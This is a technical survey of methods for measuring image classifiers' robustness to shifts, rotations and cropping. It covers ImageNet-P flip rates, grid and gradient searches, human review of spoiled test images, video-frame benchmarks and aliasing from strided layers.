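Some researchers, such as Zhang (2019) in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, define consistency as how often a classifier gives the same answer for two random shifts of an image. This score can differ from one based on comparison with the unshifted image. Suppose a classifier labels the central crop of a photograph "terrier", and gives the same label for nine in ten shifts and "apso" for the rest. Consistency with the central crop is 90 percent, but two random shifts agree in $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82 percent, of cases.

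Papers also draw shifts from different ranges. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) draws both shifts from 0 to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, whereas *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) draws them from 1 to 64 pixels along the diagonal. On average, two random draws are about 11 pixels apart along each axis in the first paper and 21 in the second, so their consistency figures aren't comparable.

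### Flip rates along a sequence

ImageNet-P is a widely used set of ready-made image sequences for counting how often a classifier's prediction flips between neighbouring frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built it from ImageNet's validation photographs in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Each sequence has more than 30 frames and shows one photograph under one gradually applied change. In a translation sequence, the photograph slides from right to left, one pixel per frame. The three other geometric changes are rotation, rescaling and tilt (a slight turn in three dimensions). The remaining six changes are kinds of noise, blur, snow and brightness.

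For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x_j^{(i)}$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability is

$$FP = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

Noise sequences are an exception. Their frames have no natural order, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each one with the clean photograph.

Comparing each frame with the one before it measures how often the answer changes, regardless of how long each change lasts. If a classifier answers "terrier" for the first of 31 frames and "apso" for the other 30, its flip probability is 1 in 30, even though all 30 later frames disagree with the first. If it alternates between the two names, its flip probability is 100 percent, but only half of the later frames disagree with the first. In the ten-photograph example, neighbouring columns differ in 8 of 50 cases, or 16 percent, while comparisons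 with the unshifted photograph differ in 10 percent.

Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that changes of unequal difficulty count about equally. They call this ratio the flip rate, which is different from the flip rate defined earlier. The table shows the effect for ResNet-50. Its last column is the product of the first two.

| Change | AlexNet's flip probability | ResNet-50 relative to AlexNet | ResNet-50's own flip probability |
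|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Rescaling | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |

ResNet-50's answers change least often under tilt. Its ratio is worst there only because tilt seldom changed AlexNet's answers either. The last column shows how often a user would see a different answer.

The main score, the mean flip rate, averages the ratios for all ten kinds of change. ResNet-50 scores 58.0 percent and the older VGG-19 scores 66.9, where lower is better. Over the four geometric changes alone, their averages are about 50 and 51 percent, so the mean flip rate is a poor basis for choosing between these two networks when shifts and rotations are the concern.

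Hendrycks and Dietterich also scored changes in the five highest-ranked classes. Their measure gives a penalty of 2 points for swapping the first and second classes and 1 point for swapping the fifth and sixth, so it detects some of the instability that is missed by counting only changes in the top class. They avoided using the networks' probabilities because networks differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

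The ImageNet-P paper discourages training on the benchmark's own changes but allows ordinary random crops, although it acknowledges that cropping overlaps with translation. In practice, it is hard to separate permitted augmentation from training on the benchmark's changes. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) reports significant gains on ImageNet-P and discusses the possible influence of RandAugment, which alters training images at random.

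### Four ways to search

ImageNet-P applies changes in a fixed order, without searching for the damaging ones. Engstrom and colleagues did search for them, among rotations of up to 30 degrees and translations of up to about 10 percent of the image size in each direction. They compared four methods.

The first method draws one shift and one angle at random from the range for each image, applies them and classifies the result. This takes one extra run of the classifier per image and estimates how well the classifier performs under a typical change.

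The worst-of-$k$ method repeats the draw $k$ times and keeps the version on which the classifier does worst. They used $k = 10$. If a share $p$ of the range fools the classifier on an image, ten draws find a failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

The chance of finding a position that fools the classifier is 89 percent when a fifth of the range does so and 10 percent when a hundredth does. The method therefore usually catches images that fail in many positions and usually misses those that fail in only a few.

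A grid search tries a fixed list of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues used 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, all equally spaced, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. The angles are two degrees apart, and on ImageNet the shifts are 0, 12 and 24 pixels in either direction. An image counts as correct only if the classifier is right on all 775 versions. Testing the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs this way would take up to 38.75 million runs, or about 11 hours at a thousand images a second. A tester who needs only worst-case accuracy can move on to the next image after the first wrong answer, but measuring consistency requires every run.

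The fourth method follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of shift and angle raises the network's loss fastest. The loss grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. Rendering with bilinear interpolation makes the loss change smoothly enough to calculate this direction. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random shift and angle and took 200 steps, each 1 percent of the range. This method needs access to the network's internal numbers, while a tester can run the other three on a commercial service that returns only answers.

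### What the searches found

The table shows the percent accuracy of standard networks from 2017 to 2019. The MNIST network was a small convolutional network, and the other two were residual networks, with ResNet-50 used for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Unchanged | One random draw | Worst of ten | Gradient | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
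| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

The network that classifies MNIST digits almost perfectly gets about three quarters of them wrong at one or more points in the grid. Of the ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 originally classified correctly, 41 percent were classified correctly at every point. People have to check whether every image found by the grid search still shows its class.

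Ten random tries take less computation than the grid, but how well they replace it depends on the dataset. They produce 81 percent of the grid's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63 percent on ImageNet and only 35 percent on MNIST. This suggests that the MNIST network tends to fail in a small part of the range, where ten draws seldom land. A tester with a new dataset can compare the two methods on a few hundred images before relying on ten draws.

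Combining shifts with rotations also matters most on MNIST. Accuracy there fell to 89.8 percent with the grid of shifts alone and 71.0 percent with the grid of rotations alone, but to 26.0 percent with both together. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 60.4 percent with shifts alone and 45.0 percent with rotations alone. Those two losses add up to 46.5 points, close to the 44.5 points lost in the combined search.

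On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did surprisingly badly, with 200 steps achieving about as much as a single random draw. Gradient methods are the standard tool for finding harmful changes to individual pixels, where Engstrom and colleagues say that different starting points tend to lead to similarly damaging results. A shift and rotation together have only three numbers to adjust, while an ImageNet image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

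Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against shift and angle for a few random images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only moves toward higher loss stops at the nearest peak, even if the classifier still classifies the image correctly there. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow. The angles that fooled the ImageNet classifiers didn't form one continuous range. A classifier can be wrong at 8 degrees and right again at 10, so testing only the ends of the range would miss failures.

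A grid can miss failures between its points. On ImageNet, it tests only 25 of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible whole-pixel shifts, and Azulay and Weiss had found that even a one-pixel shift could change an answer. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 31.4 percent, and probably lower. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same range on 32-pixel images and found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly. This is weaker evidence for ImageNet, where neighbouring grid shifts are 12 pixels apart, compared with 1.5 pixels on the smaller images.

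Even a grid of every whole-pixel shift leaves out the positions between pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) points out that a moving camera rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. It also shows that searching fractional shifts can lower the accuracy of networks that are fully invariant to whole-pixel shifts. Someone could exploit this, for example, by moving about in front of a face scanner until it reports a match. Worst-case accuracy is therefore the relevant measure for such a scanner. Consistency is a better measure for an app that sorts holiday photographs, because their framing is more or less random.

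Later networks appear more stable, judging by the figures for DINOv2, but those figures cover only shifts of a few pixels. Training on transformations found by search also raises the grid-search scores considerably.

### Did cropping cause the failures?

Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with black and cut off whatever left the frame, so some test images were missing part of the object. To check whether this explained the results, they added a black border to every image, wide enough that nothing could leave the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images. Accuracies are again in percent.

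| Dataset and rendering | Unchanged | Full grid | Shifts only | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cropped | 92.6 | 2.8 | 66.2 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.8 | 6.6 | 83.4 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet, cropped | 76.0 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.6 | 15.4 | 28.0 | 23.8 |

On ImageNet, the grid search reduced accuracy more when images were placed on a black canvas than when they were cropped, so a classifier can fail badly even when the whole image is visible. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that cropping isn't the reason for the drop in accuracy.

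That conclusion is too strong for CIFAR-10. The search over shifts lowered the score by 26 points with cropping but only 8 on the canvas, so cropping may account for a good part of the failures under shifts on those small images. Rotations were just as harmful without cropping. Yang and colleagues cite the check as a reason to use only the cropped version, saying that the two versions gave similar results. The results were roughly similar for the combined search on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where one score is twice the other.

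The check also doesn't show what share of the cropped ImageNet failures came from missing content. The padded networks were trained separately, on images with a wide black border, and their lower scores may reflect that training. Measuring the share would require using the same network and a filter that keeps the object in view, as in Kurscheidt and Hein's later test.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. The standard network's grid accuracy was 5.4 percent with mirrored filling and 8.1 percent with black filling. The main results list 2.8 percent for what appears to be the same network with black filling, an unexplained difference about twice as large as the effect of mirroring. The filling mattered much more for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. One trained with black gaps scored 59.9 percent on test images with black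 gaps and 40.6 percent on test images with mirrored ones.

### One fixed change to every image

Accuracy falls much less in a test without any search. In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) applied the same change to all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and measured accuracy again. The table shows the loss in percentage points, with both directions for rotations.

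| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 1.6 and 1.7 | 1.2 and 1.4 | 2.1 and 2.2 | 1.3 and 1.5 |
| Rotation by 25° | 6.7 and 6.7 | 5.1 and 5.2 | 7.5 and 7.4 | 5.3 and 5.4 |
| Shift right by 10% of the width | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Shrinking to 80% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Rotating images by 10 degrees lowers the accuracy of the two larger models, ResNet-152 and the vision transformer ViT-L/16, by little over a point. Engstrom and colleagues' grid search lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 44 points. Most of that gap comes from differences between the tests. A fixed rotation adds errors only on photographs that the model misclassifies at that angle, and these are partly offset by photographs that it classifies correctly only after the rotation. The grid search counts a photograph as wrong if the model misclassifies it under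 any of 775 combinations of rotation and translation, and its rotations go up to 30 degrees.

The search doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Engstrom and colleagues also rotated each photograph once by a random angle of up to 30 degrees, and ResNet-50 lost 8 points. Interpolating between Maheshwari's angles suggests a loss of about 3.5 points for the same experiment. The studies used separately trained copies of ResNet-50 and different rotation software, and either could be responsible.

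Maheshwari's smallest shifts show how accuracy can hide flips. When the photographs moved left by 2 percent of their width, ViT-L/16's accuracy rose from 78.05 to 78.18 percent, or 65 more correct answers overall. If 3 percent of the answers had changed, which would be normal for a shift of a few pixels, about 1,500 photographs would have a new answer, and the change in accuracy would reflect almost none of them.

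Maheshwari instead compares these losses with the gains used to claim progress for new methods. Those gains are often a point or less, and a 10-degree rotation can cause a larger loss.

### What to publish with the score

A paper should first give the range of transformations in degrees and in pixels of the network's input, because "10 percent" means 3 pixels in one dataset and 24 in another. The grid or the number of random draws is just as important. Adding transformations can only lower a worst-case score, so staying correct under 25 shifts is not equivalent to staying correct under 2,401. For random draws, the paper should also give $k$ and how much the score varies when the draws are repeated.

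The tester should report how the images were rendered, including the resizing software, the order of the steps and what fills the gaps left by a shift or rotation. Any report of consistency should state whether it compares each shifted image with the central crop or two random shifts with each other. If the images were filtered, the tester should also give the rule used, the number of photographs left and the classifier's ordinary accuracy on those photographs.

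Uncertainty depends on the number of photographs. For a share $p$ measured on $N$ photographs, the 95 percent margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A worst-case consistency of 86 percent on 1,000 photographs is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Trying ten shifts on each photograph doesn't give 10,000 independent samples, because flips cluster on the same photographs. The tester can estimate the margin for consistency from the spread of the per-photograph averages. The margin covers only the choice of photographs. A grid that is too coarse makes the score too high however many photographs are tested.

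Two classifiers tested on the same photographs call for a paired comparison. Suppose classifier A passes and B fails on 30 of 1,000 photographs, and the reverse happens on 12. The difference is 1.8 points, and with $b = 30$ and $c = 12$ its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = 0.65 \text{ points}$$

The 95 percent range for A's lead then runs from about 0.5 to 3.1 points, so A is probably better. If both classifiers pass about 90 percent of the photographs, treating their scores as independent would give a margin of 2.6 points either side, and the range would include zero.

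A complete entry for an invented test could read: "We tested ResNet-50 on 12,000 ImageNet validation photographs whose bounding box stays inside every crop window. We resized the shorter side to 256 pixels with Pillow, then took 224-pixel crops at all 121 whole-pixel shifts of up to 5 pixels each way. Accuracy on the central crop was 80.1 percent, consistency with the central crop was 93.0 percent, worst-case consistency was 78.0 percent, and worst-case accuracy was 70.5 ± 0.8 percent."

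## Checking the failures with people and real footage

A worst-case score also counts failures on pictures from which the transformation has removed the object. Software testers often ignore this problem. They use metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs on related inputs, because it needs no labels. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), on systems that find similar pictures, treats any deviation after a meaning-preserving change as a fault, without human labels. That works only if the change does preserve the meaning, and a tester who searches for the worst change will find changes that don't.

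### Why a search collects spoiled pictures

Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs, and in 50 of them the object leaves the frame under 2 percent of the allowed transformations. Drawing one transformation at random per photograph will spoil about one picture. Trying the whole range will produce a spoiled version of all 50, and the classifier will almost certainly get those wrong. If the classifier also makes genuine errors on 30 other photographs in the random test and on 100 others in the search, spoiled pictures account for about 1 of 31 failures in the random test and 50 of 150 in the search.

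The share of spoiled pictures among the failures grows as classifiers get better. If the genuine errors in the search fall from 100 to 10 and the 50 spoiled pictures remain, the spoiled share rises from 33 to 83 percent. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, mention an earlier experiment of theirs that points the same way. Human judges were more likely to find an image invalid if it was made to fool a high-quality system than if it was made to fool a low-quality one.

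Even when nearly all test pictures are valid, a sizable share of the failures may come from invalid ones. In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025) altered ImageNet photographs with an image generator and report that human raters judged more than 99.7 percent to have kept their label. But if 3 pictures in 1,000 are invalid and a strong classifier fails on 20 in 1,000, the invalid pictures could make up 15 percent of its failures.

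### How to run the review

The tester should draw one random sample from the failures and another from the photographs that passed. Passes need checking because an alteration can change the true class while the classifier's answer stays the same. When Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits within their brightness limit of 0.4, people saw a different digit in 37 percent of the images made by the automated method and in 88 percent of those made by hand. A classifier that kept its original answer on these images would pass the test, so a review of failures alone would miss them.

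A search produces many versions of each photograph, so the tester has to choose one to show people. For a failure, the best choice is the version with the mildest transformation that caused an error, since it is the most likely to have preserved the true class. For a pass, the best choice is the version on which the classifier gave the true class its lowest score, because that version came closest to a failure.

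Raters should see the transformed picture alone, without the original or the classifier's answer. Someone who has just seen the whole terrier will recognise its ear in a crop, and someone who knows that the classifier said "Lhasa apso" may look for one. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) showed two assessors generated images that had changed a classifier's answer, with all information about the classifier removed. But it also gave them the name of the original class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it, so a yes shows only that they accepted that label.

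A list of classes is a stricter test. For ImageNet, it could include the original label, the classifier's answer, a few similar classes, "none of these" and "can't tell", in random order. Raters should be free to tick several, since an image may show both an ox and a barn. Riccio and Tonella used a similar list for ImageNet but asked raters to choose only one class. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports "unsure" answers separately as an ambiguity score, so doubtful pictures aren't counted under either outcome.

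The same panel should also rate the untouched photographs, since some of the original labels are wrong and some raters are careless. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on generated images, had raters label one real ImageNet photograph at the start of each class. This catches raters who have misunderstood the class, but not photographs that were already unclear. To find those, the panel needs to rate both versions of every sampled photograph. No rater should see the untouched version first, so the tester can either split the two versions between raters or show the originals at the end.

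The rule for counting an image as spoiled has to be fixed before the ratings come in, because the choice of rule can change the result. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of AI models that grade edited images, annotators judged whether an added visual cue had changed the underlying edit, answering "no", "slightly" or "yes". Some images were sham controls with no real cue, and the annotators did not know which images carried which cue. Under the rule set in advance, only "yes" counted as a failure. One cue, an inset, failed on 2 of 30 images against none of the 30 controls, which is not a significant difference. When "slightly" also counted, the inset failed on 11 of 30 against none.

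A second annotator labelled 60 of those images and agreed with the original labels on 98.3 percent. Most of that agreement would have come about by chance, because nearly every answer was "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa was 0.893, which implies a chance agreement of about 84 percent. A review of shifted photographs will have the same imbalance, since most of them will still show their class, so the tester should report kappa as well as raw agreement.

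With more than two raters, the tester also needs a threshold for agreement. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only if more than 70 percent of the panel agreed on the new label. On a panel of five, that means at least four people.

### Correcting the count

In a hypothetical test, a search finds a failure on 120 of 1,000 photographs. Raters look at a random 100 of the 120 and judge that 15 no longer show the class, which leaves 85 confirmed failures. At the same rate, 17 of the other 20 would also be genuine failures, so the corrected count is 102.

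Raters checked 100 of the 120 failures and rejected 15, so at most 105 can be genuine. Only the 20 unrated pictures add sampling uncertainty, and an interval based on draws without replacement puts the corrected count between 98 and 105. Rating those 20 would remove it. The exact 95 percent interval for 15 rejections in 100 runs from 8.7 to 23.5 percent, which would put the corrected count between 92 and 110 and so include impossible values. That wider interval is appropriate when raters see only a small part of the failures, say 100 of 5,000.

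Now suppose that raters also look at 100 of the 880 photographs that passed and find nothing recognisable in 3 of them. At that rate, about 26 of the 880 passes were not valid tests. Removing the spoiled pictures from both the passes and the failures leaves 102 failures among about 956 photographs, or 10.7 percent instead of the original 12.0. The interval for 3 in 100 is wide, from 0.6 to 8.5 percent, but across that range the failure rate only varies from 10.4 to 11.2 percent. If raters had clearly seen a different class in those pictures, the unchanged answers would be errors and should be counted as failures.

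This correction can remove too many failures, because a photograph may fail under forty transformations and the raters saw only one of them. If they reject that one, another may still be a fair test. The tester should therefore show the raters other failing versions of the 15 rejected photographs. If they accept a version of 6 of the 15, the corrected count rises from 102 to 109.

None of these intervals includes the margin for the choice of photographs, which is about 2 points either way here.

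### What people have said about generated test images

Riccio and Tonella ran the largest of these checks on images from automatic test generators, programs that alter or create pictures until a classifier gives a wrong answer. They recruited 220 people on Mechanical Turk. Two of them assessed each image, and each survey included an obvious picture to catch inattentive people. The MNIST and house-number images all started from the digit 5, and the ImageNet images all started from the class "pizza". The table gives the lowest and highest result among the generators, in percent.

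| Dataset | Images that showed some class in the dataset | Of those, images that kept the original class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81 to 100 | 54 to 99 |
| Street View house numbers | 61 to 96 | 9 to 79 |
| ImageNet | 60 to 100 | 83 to 100 |

Invariance tests need to check that an altered image keeps its original label, because a valid image can show a different digit. People accepted 90 percent of the pictures from one generator, Sinvad, as house numbers, but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. The classifier's supposed errors on the rest may well have been correct.

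The ImageNet figures are much less certain, because there were only 20 images per generator and Riccio and Tonella discarded every image on which the two raters disagreed. For Sinvad that left ten, of which six were valid and five still showed a pizza. The same rule removed between a quarter and a third of the house-number images. Those were probably the hardest to read, so the remaining images look clearer than the full set.

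Riccio and Tonella also tried two automated validators, which accept an image if it resembles the training data. These agreed with people 78 percent of the time, but on ImageNet they accepted every picture, including those that people called meaningless. On MNIST they rejected about two thirds of one generator's digits, which people could read, because the backgrounds were not fully black. Such a validator might well reject a shrunken photograph on a black canvas for an equally bad reason, and it doesn't check the image's class.

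The five generators add noise or patches, change the brightness, or alter either a generative model's representation of the image or a pen outline of it. None of them shifts, rotates or crops the whole image, so a geometric test could use the same survey method but would need its own percentages.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* found a similar problem in 2026. The assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated MNIST images that had changed a classifier's answer. The accepted share peaked at 80 percent when the generator stayed closer to typical digits. These digits were also generated, but the result supports the general point that a narrower range of changes spoils fewer images.

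### Taking the allowed range from human performance

A tester can also use people to set the range of changes before the search. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, required a classifier to cope with any change that doesn't affect people's performance. About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they showed a car. Five people rated each image, original or altered, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. For each of eight kinds of change, Hu and colleagues sorted 1,000 pairs of original and altered images by how much the picture had visibly changed, then looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

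Hu and colleagues measured people's consistency as well as their accuracy, and the limits for the two sometimes differed a lot. On a scale of visible change from 0 to 1, people's accuracy held up to 0.77 when the contrast changed, but their answers began to differ from those they gave for the originals at 0.28. So people's answers change too, at least when they see an image only briefly, and the changes partly cancel out in the accuracy score. Hu and colleagues allowed for this by comparing consistency with its level on barely altered images instead of requiring perfect consistency. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, although on ImageNet photographs the accuracy gaps were under one point.

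All eight changes, including blur, frost, noise and brightness, affected picture quality rather than geometry. The scale of visible change couldn't handle geometric changes because it compares two pictures place by place and suits only changes that weaken the local signal or add noise. A shift of a few pixels could register as a large change even though a person would barely see it.

The rest of the procedure would still work with a different scale, such as the angle for rotations or the visible share of the object for crops. A tester who copies it should consider the number of ratings, because the limit is set where the drop in human performance becomes statistically significant. With few ratings, only a large drop is significant, so the range will be wider.

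*Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) gives human thresholds on natural images of 3.6 degrees for rotation, 3 percent for size and 0.23 degrees of the visual field for translation. If a 224-pixel picture fills 10 degrees of someone's view, that translation is about five pixels. These appear to be the points at which people notice a change. People can still recognise a dog when it is tilted much further than that, so these thresholds can't replace checking a classifier's failures with people.

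Recent tools that use geometric changes tend to assume that the label stays the same. *TestifAI* (2026) defines its changes, including rotations, as ones expected to keep the label. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, describes translation, padding with cropping and a 30-degree rotation as preserving the content for a human observer. It makes a partial exception for questions about spatial relations, because a rotation can change what counts as left or above. The assumption is reasonable at these sizes for most photographs of everyday objects, but a person still has to check the failures that a search finds.

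### Neighbouring frames of a video

Video provides unedited test images. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart usually show the same object in almost the same place, so a classifier should give it the same label in both. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) turned this into a worst-case test in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They picked a random frame from each video and took up to ten frames before it and ten after, covering about 0.3 seconds in each direction.

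Four expert annotators then compared every neighbour with the chosen frame, one pair at a time, because people easily miss large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They rejected a pair if it showed significant motion, blur or change of background, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They rejected 19 percent of the pairs, so one frame's label often can't be safely applied to another, even within a third of a second of real footage.

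This left two sets. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 chosen frames and 21,070 accepted pairs, and YTBB-Robust, from YouTube videos, has 2,030 chosen frames and 36,827 accepted pairs. A classifier passes a group of neighbouring frames only if it classifies every one correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers from 2019 or earlier.

| Classifier | Test set | Chosen frame | Worst neighbour | Drop in points |
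|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | YTBB-Robust | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | YTBB-Robust | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

The median drop across classifiers was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. Training on video frames raised accuracy substantially but hardly reduced the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

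Shankar and colleagues also measured the effect of the human review. Based on their reported accuracies, ResNet-152's drop without it would have been 16.2 points instead of 14.6 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 10.0 instead of 8.2 on YTBB-Robust. Dissimilar frames therefore caused only a small part of the failures. Even that part may be overstated, because the review also left fewer neighbours per set, giving the classifier fewer chances to fail.

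An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which used no human review, found a loss of only about 3 percent on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Most of the difference comes from the scoring. Gu and colleagues measured how often the classifier was still right on frames exactly a given distance away, which is closer to measuring consistency than the worst case.

Unlike a shifted photograph, a neighbouring video frame may also differ in blur, lighting or background, and video compression adds artifacts. Shankar and colleagues tested the effect of compression by leaving out one type of frame at a time. The drop stayed between 10.2 and 14.4 points, and they concluded that compression was not a major cause. However, the lowest figure came from only 415 chosen frames, so compression could still account for some of the loss.

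The object can also turn in depth, which no shift or crop can imitate. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) studies nine widely used vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, and describes "accidental" viewpoints that hide an object's structure, such as an angle that conceals what a painting is. The annotators' rule about distinctive features should have removed the worst of these from the video sets, but smaller turns remain. A failure on a neighbouring frame therefore can't be attributed to movement across the frame alone. To isolate that movement, a tester could measure how far the object moved between the two frames and shift the crop of the chosen frame by the same distance.

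The classifiers in the table are at least seven years old, so the drops shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. *Instant Video Models* (2025) describes flicker between frames as a significant problem for models that enhance images, and proposes add-on modules to make image-based networks more stable on video. Shankar and colleagues' two sets are public, so a tester can run a newer classifier on them. With 1,109 chosen frames, a score of 70 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of nearly 3 points either way.

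## Finding out why a classifier fails

Once raters have confirmed that a shifted terrier still looks like a terrier, the tester knows that the classifier is at fault, but not why it failed. Researchers have found three main causes. The network may sample its intermediate results too coarsely, it may have learned to be stable only for photographs like those it trained on, or it may use an object's position in the frame to predict its class. Each cause leaves a different pattern in the scores, and a tester can look for most of these patterns without access to the network's internals.

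### Why skipping positions breaks invariance

The responses of one convolutional filter, one for each position, form a feature map. Let $r(x)$ be the response at position $x$. If the filter visits every position and the image shifts by $\delta$, the response at $x$ becomes $r(x-\delta)$. Summing the map over all positions then gives

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

because both sums contain the same numbers in a different order. Azulay and Weiss conclude that a network is fully translation invariant if its filters visit every position and its last step sums each map. This holds for any pattern, even one that never appeared in training, as long as no response falls off the edge of the map.

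Practical networks break the first condition. A layer with a stride of $s$ keeps only the responses at positions $0, s, 2s, \ldots$ After a shift by $\delta$, the network adds up the values $r(si-\delta)$ instead, which differ from the original ones unless $\delta$ is a multiple of $s$. Strides also multiply from layer to layer. ResNet-50 halves its maps five times, so its overall step is 32 pixels. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss give an overall step of 60. It is then exactly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of 60 both horizontally and vertically, which is 1 in 60 × 60 = 3,600. For all other shifts the scores can change, though often by too little to change the predicted class.

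A stride doesn't have to do damage. The sampling theorem, a basic result of signal processing, states that regularly spaced samples determine a signal completely if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. In that case, the skipped responses can be rebuilt from the kept ones at positions $x_i$ with a fixed interpolation function $B$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

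Summing both sides over every $x$ gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x-x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is the same for every $i$. The left side doesn't change when the image shifts, so the sum over the kept positions doesn't either. Smooth maps therefore survive a stride, and maps with sharp peaks don't.

Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show why blurring before sampling, the usual advice, isn't enough for a neural network, which also applies a nonlinearity after most filters. A nonlinearity is a simple operation on each value, such as setting everything below a threshold to zero. The example uses two seven-value signals. Each is all zeros except for a single 1, which is one place earlier in the second signal.

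| Step | First signal | Shifted signal | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in place 4 | 1 in place 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Blurred with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 1 4 6 4 1 in places 2 to 6 | 1 4 6 4 1 in places 1 to 5 | 16 and 16 |
| Only places 1, 3, 5 and 7 kept | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Values below 5 set to 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

The sums of the blurred signals still agree after sampling, but they differ once the threshold is applied. Applying the threshold before sampling gives the same result and shows why. The threshold reduces each blurred hump to a single 6, a spike as sharp as the original signal, and whether a stride of 2 keeps that spike depends on its position. Azulay and Weiss call the threshold a ReLU, the most common nonlinearity, with a bias of 5. A true ReLU would also subtract the 5 and leave a 1 instead of a 6, but the sums would still differ. A perfect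 blur filter doesn't help either. It produces kept values of 1 for one signal and at most about 0.64 for the other, so a threshold between the two keeps the first and deletes the second.

Aliasing can also make a pattern move the wrong way. Suppose a feature map has five stripes across its width and the next layer keeps eight samples. Eight samples can represent at most four stripes, and these eight are the same as samples of a three-stripe pattern, so later layers receive three stripes instead of five. When the image shifts right, the three false stripes move left by five thirds of the distance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect, with parts of a signal moving by the wrong amount and sometimes in the opposite direction.

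### Scores that rise and fall with the stride

If aliasing is the cause, the score should recover whenever the shift realigns the image with the network's sampling grid. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) showed this on MNIST in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*. They shifted digits across the input of a simple network that used one pooling size and ended by averaging each feature map over all positions. With a pooling size of 2, accuracy peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels and dropped in between. With sizes of 3 and 4, the peaks moved to multiples of 3 and 4.

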